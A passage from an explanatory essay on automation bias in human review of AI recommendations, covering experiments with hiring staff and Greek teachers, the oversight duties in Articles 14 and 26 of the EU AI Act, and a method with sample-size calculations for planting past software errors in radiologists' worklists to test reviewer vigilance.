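The professionals who used the generic system had even read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the experiment paid them for choosing applicants who performed well and paid nothing for fairness. A bank that rewards staff the same way should probably expect similar results. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

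### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether reviewers correct a machine less readily than a colleague. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work that either a colleague or an AI had given 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while the others saw work with only one right answer, for which the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

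The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they believed an AI had given it. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which their abstract reports as 22%. The difference for the lenient mark was not significant.

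The label had a small effect compared with the error that remained under either label. Teachers only had to count the correct answers on a checklist, yet their marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. This supports the objection to Qazi's first trial that people handle bad advice poorly whoever gives it. But every suggested mark was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether teachers would have left a fair mark alone.

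Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more competent in both scenarios. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been partly justifying their choice. Schools should not base training on this explanation yet.

### What Article 14 requires

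The European Union's AI Act relies on human review for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and medicine. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
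- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

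Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

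A provider could probably meet the wording on automation bias with an on-screen warning, a training module and an override button, which would make reviewers aware of the problem and able to act on it. But these measures might not improve anyone's decisions. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given wrong suggestions. In the Commission's own study, a written warning did not make participants follow the discriminatory system any less.

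Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", which gives a regulator grounds to object to measures that exist only on paper. But it sets no minimum for the share of errors reviewers catch and no maximum for the share of correct recommendations they reject. A provider might cite a high override rate as proof of effective oversight, although reviewers who simply distrust the system would also override it often.

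A requirement for evidence from tests would be harder to satisfy with a formality. The Parliament Magazine published a call for mandatory tests of human oversight while the Act was still a proposal. Spatola wants agencies to test whether people can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it, and whether their workload leaves them time to look for those failures.

### Planting errors in live work

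An institution can run such a test on its own reviewers. In a radiology department, it might work like this:

1. Collect past mammograms whose correct grades are now known, including some that the software graded wrongly.
2. Remove anything that identifies them as old, and mix them into the daily list at a low rate, such as one in 50. Tell the radiologists that the list contains test cases, but not which ones.
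3. Intercept the grades for the test cases, so that nobody contacts a patient because of them.
4. Assign radiologists at random to the current screen or a new one.
5. Count the wrong suggestions they reject (catches) and the right ones they reject (false alarms), and record whether the grade they enter instead is correct.

The software's own past mistakes make better test cases than invented ones, which may be unusually easy to spot. The sample is still imperfect because it includes only mistakes that somebody discovered. Test cases also have to be rare, because radiologists might search differently if errors became common, as the annotators did when targets were frequent.

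The department should use the results to judge the screen and the workload, and tell radiologists this in advance. Radiologists who expect to be punished for missing a test case have a reason to reject anything that looks slightly odd, which would increase both catches and false alarms.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of wrong recommendations limits how much a test can show. If reviewers catch a share *c*₁ of errors with the old screen and *c*₂ with the new one, each group needs about

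*n* = 7.85 × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₂ − *c*₁)²

wrong recommendations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last two columns show how many ordinary cases each group would have to review to meet that many errors without planting any.

| Share of errors caught, old and new screen | Wrong recommendations per group | Cases per group if 5% are wrong | Cases per group if 1% are wrong |
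|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 55 | 1,100 | 5,500 |
| 25% and 40% | 150 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 25% and 35% | 326 | 6,520 | 32,600 |

These numbers hold only if every judgement is independent. But some radiologists are more careful than others, so 15 judgements from one person provide less information than one judgement from each of 15 people. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of errors each reviewer sees and *r* is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With 15 errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4. The 150 errors in the middle row become 360, which requires 24 radiologists in each group. If each radiologist reads 50 cases a day, one of them with a planted error, the test takes three weeks.

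Measuring false alarms takes far more cases than measuring catches, because even small changes in the false-alarm rate matter. If a system is right 95% of the time, then by the break-even rule, rejecting 0.8 points more of the right recommendations cancels out a 15-point rise in the share of errors caught. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 5.8% takes about 12,500 right recommendations per group, before any correction for differences between reviewers. A test large enough to show that reviewers catch more errors with a new screen can therefore be much too small to show that the screen does more good than harm.

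Correct recommendations are plentiful in ordinary work, and the department can count false alarms by having experts re-examine only the recommendations that reviewers rejected. It can also have each radiologist alternate between the two screens from week to week, so that differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. But habits from one screen may carry over to the other. Occasional hedges, for example, seemed to make people more careful with unhedged answers too.

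A small department can still learn something from a few dozen planted errors, as long as it does not claim too much. If its radiologists catch all of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. To show that they miss fewer than 5%, they would have to catch about 60 in a row.

The same method can test working conditions as well as displays. A hospital could randomly vary how many mammograms it schedules per shift and compare how many planted errors its radiologists catch. If they catch many more with 40 mammograms than with 60, reducing the caseload may help more than buying a new display.
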